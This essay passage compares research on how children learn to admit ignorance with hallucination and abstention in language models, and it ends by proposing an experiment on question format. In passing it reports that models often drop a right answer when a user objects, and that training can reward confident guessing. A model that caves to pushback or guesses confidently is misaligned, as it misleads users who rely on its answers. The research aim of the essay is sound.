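In two studies by Roebers and colleagues, which Brubacher and colleagues summarize, children aged 6 to 8 and adults watched a video and answered questions about it three weeks later. One group had to answer every question. A second group could say "I don't know". A third group could also say "I don't know" without gaining or losing anything, but earned tokens for right answers and lost them for wrong ones. The children could exchange their tokens for a prize.

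At every age, the third group gave the most accurate reports and said "I don't know" most often, while the group that had to answer every question gave the least accurate reports. But the third group also learned after each question whether its answer had been right, so either the tokens or the feedback could have helped. Roebers and Schneider (2005) later separated the two in an experiment, and children did best when they had both. Even 6-year-olds can therefore be selective about which memories they report if they have a reason to be and get regular feedback.

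Preschoolers seem to benefit less from experience, at least when they predict how much they will remember. Meyer and colleagues cite "Persistent overconfidence despite practice" (Lipko, Dunlosky and Merriman, 2009) as evidence that preschoolers keep predicting better memory performance than they achieve. This is compatible with Roebers's results, because her participants were older and had to decide whether to give one particular answer, which is easier than predicting a total before trying to remember anything.

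Some kinds of experience do help younger children. In Lapidow, Killeen and Walker (2022), preschoolers were confident and then found out that they were wrong. According to Meyer and colleagues, this helped them judge their uncertainty on later trials. The surprise contradicts a specific claim the child has just made, so the child doesn't have to work out where they went wrong, as they would after a disappointing total.

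### How feedback can do harm

Feedback helps only if it tells children something true about their answers. Warren, Hulse-Trotter and Tubbs (1991) warned first graders, sixth graders and adults that some questions about a story would be "tricky". The warning made all three groups less likely to agree with leading questions. The researchers then told participants they had not done well and asked the questions again. First graders who had heard the warning became more likely to change their answers to non-leading questions. According to Brubacher and colleagues, the warning had made the youngest children more doubtful of their memories, at least when negative feedback followed.

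Even repeating a question can work as negative feedback, because a child may assume that the first answer was wrong. *The effect of question repetition within interviews on young children's eyewitness recall* (2006) tested 136 children aged 5, 7 and 9, who watched a live presentation and a week later heard 20 questions, some of them unanswerable, three times each. With repetition, the children became less accurate on the unanswerable questions, and they were more likely to change their answers to those questions than to the answerable ones.

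Interviewers can reduce this pressure by explaining why they are repeating a question. In an experiment by Howie, Sheehan and colleagues (2004), described by Brubacher and colleagues, the interviewer told some children that she had a sore hand and couldn't take notes. These children were more likely to replace wrong answers with right ones, and the 4- and 5-year-olds were also less likely to give up right ones.

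Praise can do more damage than criticism when it rewards the answer an adult expects. Garven, Wood and Malpass (2000) interviewed 120 children aged 5 to 7 about a man who had visited their classroom. Under ordinary questioning, the children agreed with 12% of false accusations against him. When the interviewer praised the expected answers, they agreed with 35%. Praise raised agreement with fantastic claims, such as that he had taken them away in a helicopter, from 5% to 52%. The children repeated many of these claims in a second interview without praise.

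That experiment alone can't show how many of the children believed what they said. Ackil and Zaragoza (1998) looked at memory more directly. First graders, third and fourth graders, and college students watched a film clip and then had to invent answers to questions about events that had not happened in it. Psychologists call this forced confabulation, although at first it is closer to guessing, because participants usually know they are making something up. A week later, people in all three age groups remembered some of their inventions as events they had seen in the film, and the children did so more often than the college students.

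Zaragoza, Payment and colleagues (2001) then tested what happens when an interviewer confirms an invented answer. The interviewer told participants that some of their forced answers were right and gave only a neutral reply to others. A week later, participants were more likely to remember the confirmed inventions as real and more confident about them. One to two months later, they were also more likely to mention them without being asked. All the participants were college students, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly confirmation affects children. The effect could well be larger in children, since they were more prone to false memories in Ackil and Zaragoza's experiment.

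## What the research on children can and cannot show about models

A child who names a toy they never saw looks a lot like a language model that makes up a birthday, so it is tempting to look for a remedy in child psychology. The argument would go like this:

1. Children and language models both answer questions when they don't know the answer.
2. They do so for similar reasons.
3. So what helps children admit ignorance should also help models.

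Published comparisons usually include only part of this argument. Both fields use the word "metacognition" to mean monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. The child psychologist John Flavell coined it in the 1970s, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) come close to making the full argument in their survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*. They write that training and experience can correct people's misjudgments of their own ability, even in children as young as three, and that such findings may help in building AI systems. But the evidence on young children is mixed, since preschoolers who practised predicting how much they would remember stayed overconfident. Steyvers and Peters (2025) also note in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* that training helps both people and models, but they give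 as much space to the differences between the two.

Others compare models to pupils taking a test. Kalai and colleagues liken a model to a pupil who guesses on a multiple-choice test instead of leaving a blank. The author of Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* used to fill in "C" on such tests, but never wrote "Thomas Edison" when a short-answer question asked for an unknown inventor, although that would sometimes have been right. The essay's explanation is that shame stops pupils from making wild guesses, whereas models have no shame and their training rewards lucky guesses without punishing wrong ones. (That fits a correctness reward better than pretraining, where any probability on a wrong date leaves less for the right one and so raises the loss.)

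The exam comparison relies on very little psychology, because this kind of marking rewards guessing by any test-taker, human or model. That is a good reason to change the marking, but it doesn't suggest that a method for teaching children will work on a model.

### One word for several failures

Children and models do both answer without knowing. But calling it "confabulation" in both cases makes the behaviors look more alike than they are.

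*LLMs confabulate not hallucinate* (2023), a blog post, calls the behavior of language models "identical" to that of amnesic patients who invent stories. Neurologists use "confabulation" for several conditions. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, distinguishes stray errors in memory tests, plausible false statements in conversation, fantastic stories, and false beliefs that patients act on. One of his patients, a retired psychiatrist in hospital after an aneurysm burst, believed she worked there and kept leaving therapy sessions to see patients. A model's invented birthday most resembles the false statements in conversation. Schnider thinks a wish to fill gaps or avoid embarrassment explains only some of those.

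Patients who confabulate can also say "I don't know". *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) cites studies that asked such patients what they had done on 13 March 1985 or who was president of Mexico in 1975. The patients didn't confabulate on questions like these, which healthy people can't answer either. Most of their false memories were habits that they mistook for particular events. Such a patient might well do better than DeepSeek-V3 if asked for Kalai's birthday, by admitting that they don't know it.

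Confabulating patients and models also react differently to correction. The patients feel sure that they are right and strongly resist the truth, according to *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, whereas models often drop a right answer as soon as a user objects.

AI researchers don't agree on the word "hallucination" either. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, that is, they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only if the model is wrong and expresses no doubt under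 every wording and sampling setting tried. If any of them produces the right answer, the paper calls the error a "semantic illusion". The two definitions conflict, although Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers.

| Model's answers to the same question | Confabulation for Farquhar and colleagues? | Confabulation for Kim and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong at random | Yes, when wrong | No |
| A different wrong answer each time | Yes | Yes |
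| The same wrong answer each time | No | Yes |

Both definitions require a wrong answer. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* argues that a confabulation can happen to be true. This view fits the problem of admitting ignorance better, because a model that guesses Kalai's birthday correctly has no more basis for answering than one that guesses wrong.

Children and models may also guess at different kinds of questions. Children tried to answer most nonsensical yes/no questions but few nonsensical open ones. In *Hallucination, bullshit, confabulation*, Hilarius Bookbinder asked the chatbot Grok to explain an invented phrase, "13 monkeys in a blender". Grok gave a meaning and several places where the phrase had supposedly appeared. This is only one anecdote, but the question was a nonsensical open one, and most children don't guess at those.

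### Why they answer

Young children are poor at noticing that they have only part of the evidence. Their answers also depend partly on what the adult seems to expect. Children said "I don't know" more often when the interviewer had missed the event under discussion. A model has had no such social experience. When asked for a date, it guesses because its pretraining text usually supplies one, and because later training may reward correct guesses or a confident tone.

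A more promising similarity is that agreement among possible answers may be a source of confidence in both people and models. Steyvers and Peters describe a theory that people feel sure when the answers that come to mind agree. Farquhar and colleagues measure a model's uncertainty in much the same way, by sampling ten answers, grouping those with the same meaning and calculating how widely the answers are spread over the groups. Across 30 combinations of model and task, this measure predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a measure that ignored meaning.

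Psychologists and AI researchers developed these parallel ideas independently. But in the AI case the researchers do the sampling, so their result shows that a model's answers contain information about its uncertainty, not that the model uses this information before it answers.

The other similarity is that both children and models can have a sign of uncertainty without reporting it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*, a column for psychology teachers, asks whether models fail to notice that they are wrong or have learned to please people. It points out that token probabilities track accuracy better than stated confidence does, so at least part of the problem is in the reporting. Toddlers, too, could ask for help when unsure before most could say that they didn't know. But toddlers are still learning the words to say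 so, while a model may have learned not to use them.

Astral Codex Ten goes further and says that a model knows it is guessing, because features related to deception are active while it hallucinates. This claim is too strong, because the same features could respond to fiction or uncertainty, and a model can't necessarily act on an internal signal that researchers can read.

An experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that many confident errors depend on the instructions. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions, each reworded many times. When the instructions only asked for an answer, 36% of the errors were confabulations by their definition and 2% were expressions of uncertainty. When the instructions also told the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% of errors and expressions of uncertainty rose to 32%. Prompting had much less effect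 on children under 6. Few of those who wrongly claimed to know which toy was in the box admitted to guessing when asked.

The fall from 36% to 4% overstates the improvement, because a single expression of uncertainty under any wording removed an error from the confabulation category. The figures also cover only questions the model first got wrong, so they don't show how many right answers the model would have lost because of the instruction.

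In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, psychiatry researchers de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) compare confabulation in people and language models. They conclude that the two behave similarly but that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different.

### Teaching a child and updating a model

de Boer and colleagues nevertheless hope that psychiatric treatment can suggest ways to improve AI. In one kind of therapy, patients learn to ask whether a perception makes sense and whether other people share it. The researchers compare this with having a model recheck its reasoning or having several models criticize each other's answers. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, start from brain anatomy. They liken a language model to a left hemisphere without a right one to keep it in check, and give human overseers the role of the right hemisphere.

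Rechecking and human oversight may both be sound advice, but the comparison with children is hardly evidence for either. Researchers would still have to test them on models, and a good result would be just as convincing without the analogy.

The difference in how children and models learn is a bigger obstacle. Children usually get a few minutes of instruction and a few practice questions. A model trained by reinforcement learning gets 160,000 scored answers if it tries each of 20,000 questions eight times. A child can also ask why an adult corrected them, remember the occasion and apply the lesson with another adult, whereas the model gets only a score. The example of the grandmother whose age wasn't in the story was enough to help children, while Jha and colleagues' Granite model went from never abstaining to always abstaining as the reward for abstaining increased.

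A ground rule is more like a prompt than like training. A model can follow a prompt immediately, without any change to its weights, and the instruction that Kim and colleagues added is almost the same as the one interviewers give children. So this research is probably more useful to people who write prompts than to people who design rewards.

Even within a conversation, models don't learn about themselves as adults do. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which models, unlike people, struggled to adjust their confidence after seeing how well they had done. In another study, models' predictions of their own success didn't improve as they became familiar with a task. In this respect models seem more like the overconfident preschoolers, but preschoolers improve as they get older, and getting older isn't a way to train a model.

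### Ideas worth testing

The research on children can still suggest what to look for in a model:

| Finding in children | Test for a model |
|---|---|
| They guess more when the question supplies possible answers. | Ask the same questions in several formats. |
| They can act on uncertainty before they can describe it. | Compare internal signals with what the model writes. |
| Some training made them decline questions they could answer. | After any training, count the right answers lost as well as the errors avoided. |
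| Praise for the expected answer made them agree with false claims. | Check whether the feedback rewards truth or what the rater expected. |

AI researchers reached the last three ideas without help from developmental psychology. Kim and colleagues' results make the second of these look especially useful. Once the models could say "I don't know", detection methods based on uncertainty missed half of the remaining confabulations, up from about a third. Methods that use internal activations detected confabulations better than those that rely on the model's words.

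Researchers have studied question format less. Most experiments on training models to abstain used either open questions or multiple choice, and those that used both also changed the subject matter.

### An experiment on question format

The experiment adapts the toy-box task, in which young children tended to claim they knew what was in the box once they had seen the toys that might be in it, whether there were two or ten. The hypothesis is that a model will abstain less often when it is offered possible answers, even if they don't help it find the right one.

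The researchers would first ask a model several thousand open questions about people's birthplaces, each worded in ten ways. They would keep 500 questions that it always gets right and 500 that it always gets wrong. Ten wordings should be enough, since Kim and colleagues found that their labels became fairly stable at about that number.

The model would then answer every question in five formats, and could say "I don't know" in all of them. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −3 and an abstention 0, and the prompt includes these scores. This is the earlier threshold rule with τ = 0.75.

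| Format | Example | Average score for a blind guess |
|---|---|---|
| Open | In which city was she born? | Close to −3 |
| Open, after a mention | Leeds and Hull are cities in England. In which city was she born? | −1 at best |
| Yes/no | Was she born in Leeds? | −1 |
| Two options | Was she born in Leeds or Hull? | −1 |
| Ten options | Which of these ten cities was she born in? | −2.6 |

The right city would always be among the options, and "yes" would be right half the time. Blind guessing loses points in every format, so a model that can only guess should always abstain.

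A model might recognize a city among the options even if it couldn't recall it. To check, the researchers would repeat the test without letting the model abstain. If it gets about half of the unknown questions right with two options and a tenth with ten, the options haven't helped it. If it does much better, answering may be sensible, so those questions are unsuitable for the test.

The main measure would be the share of unknown questions that the model answers in each format. The share of known questions it declines would measure over-abstention. The researchers would also train a classifier to estimate from the model's internal activations whether each answer is right, training it on a separate set of questions in all five formats.

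These results would count against the hypothesis or change its meaning:

- If the model answers no more unknown questions with two options than in the open format, the hypothesis is wrong for that model. With 500 questions, and a switch between answering and abstaining on 30% of them, the margin of error is about five percentage points.
- If it answers often with two options but rarely with ten, it is responding to the odds, which the children didn't do.
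- If merely mentioning Leeds and Hull has the same effect as offering them as options, the wording of the question isn't the cause. The names may simply make an answer easier to produce.
- If the model answers more often but the classifier still predicts that it is wrong, the format has affected what the model reports more than its internal signal.

Running the test on each published checkpoint of Tülu 3 would help to find the cause. An effect that is present after pretraining can't come from human preferences or a correctness reward. It could come from text in which people nearly always answer questions like "Leeds or Hull?" with one of the two options. The model could then behave like a 4-year-old for a reason unrelated to childhood.

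### Effect sizes and the choice of method

No study of children can predict how large an effect will be in a model. Three lessons made children more likely to ask about confusing questions, but nobody can convert three lessons into a number of training steps. Results don't even carry over reliably from one model to another, as Jha and colleagues found with Granite and Qwen.

These studies also cannot settle whether imitation or reinforcement learning works better. Learning from a fox puppet could be called imitation, but the children could work out why the puppet should say "I don't know", whereas supervised fine-tuning only trains a model to reproduce the words. Winning and losing tokens could be called reinforcement learning, but the children knew the rules before they answered, while a model in training usually has to discover them from its scores.
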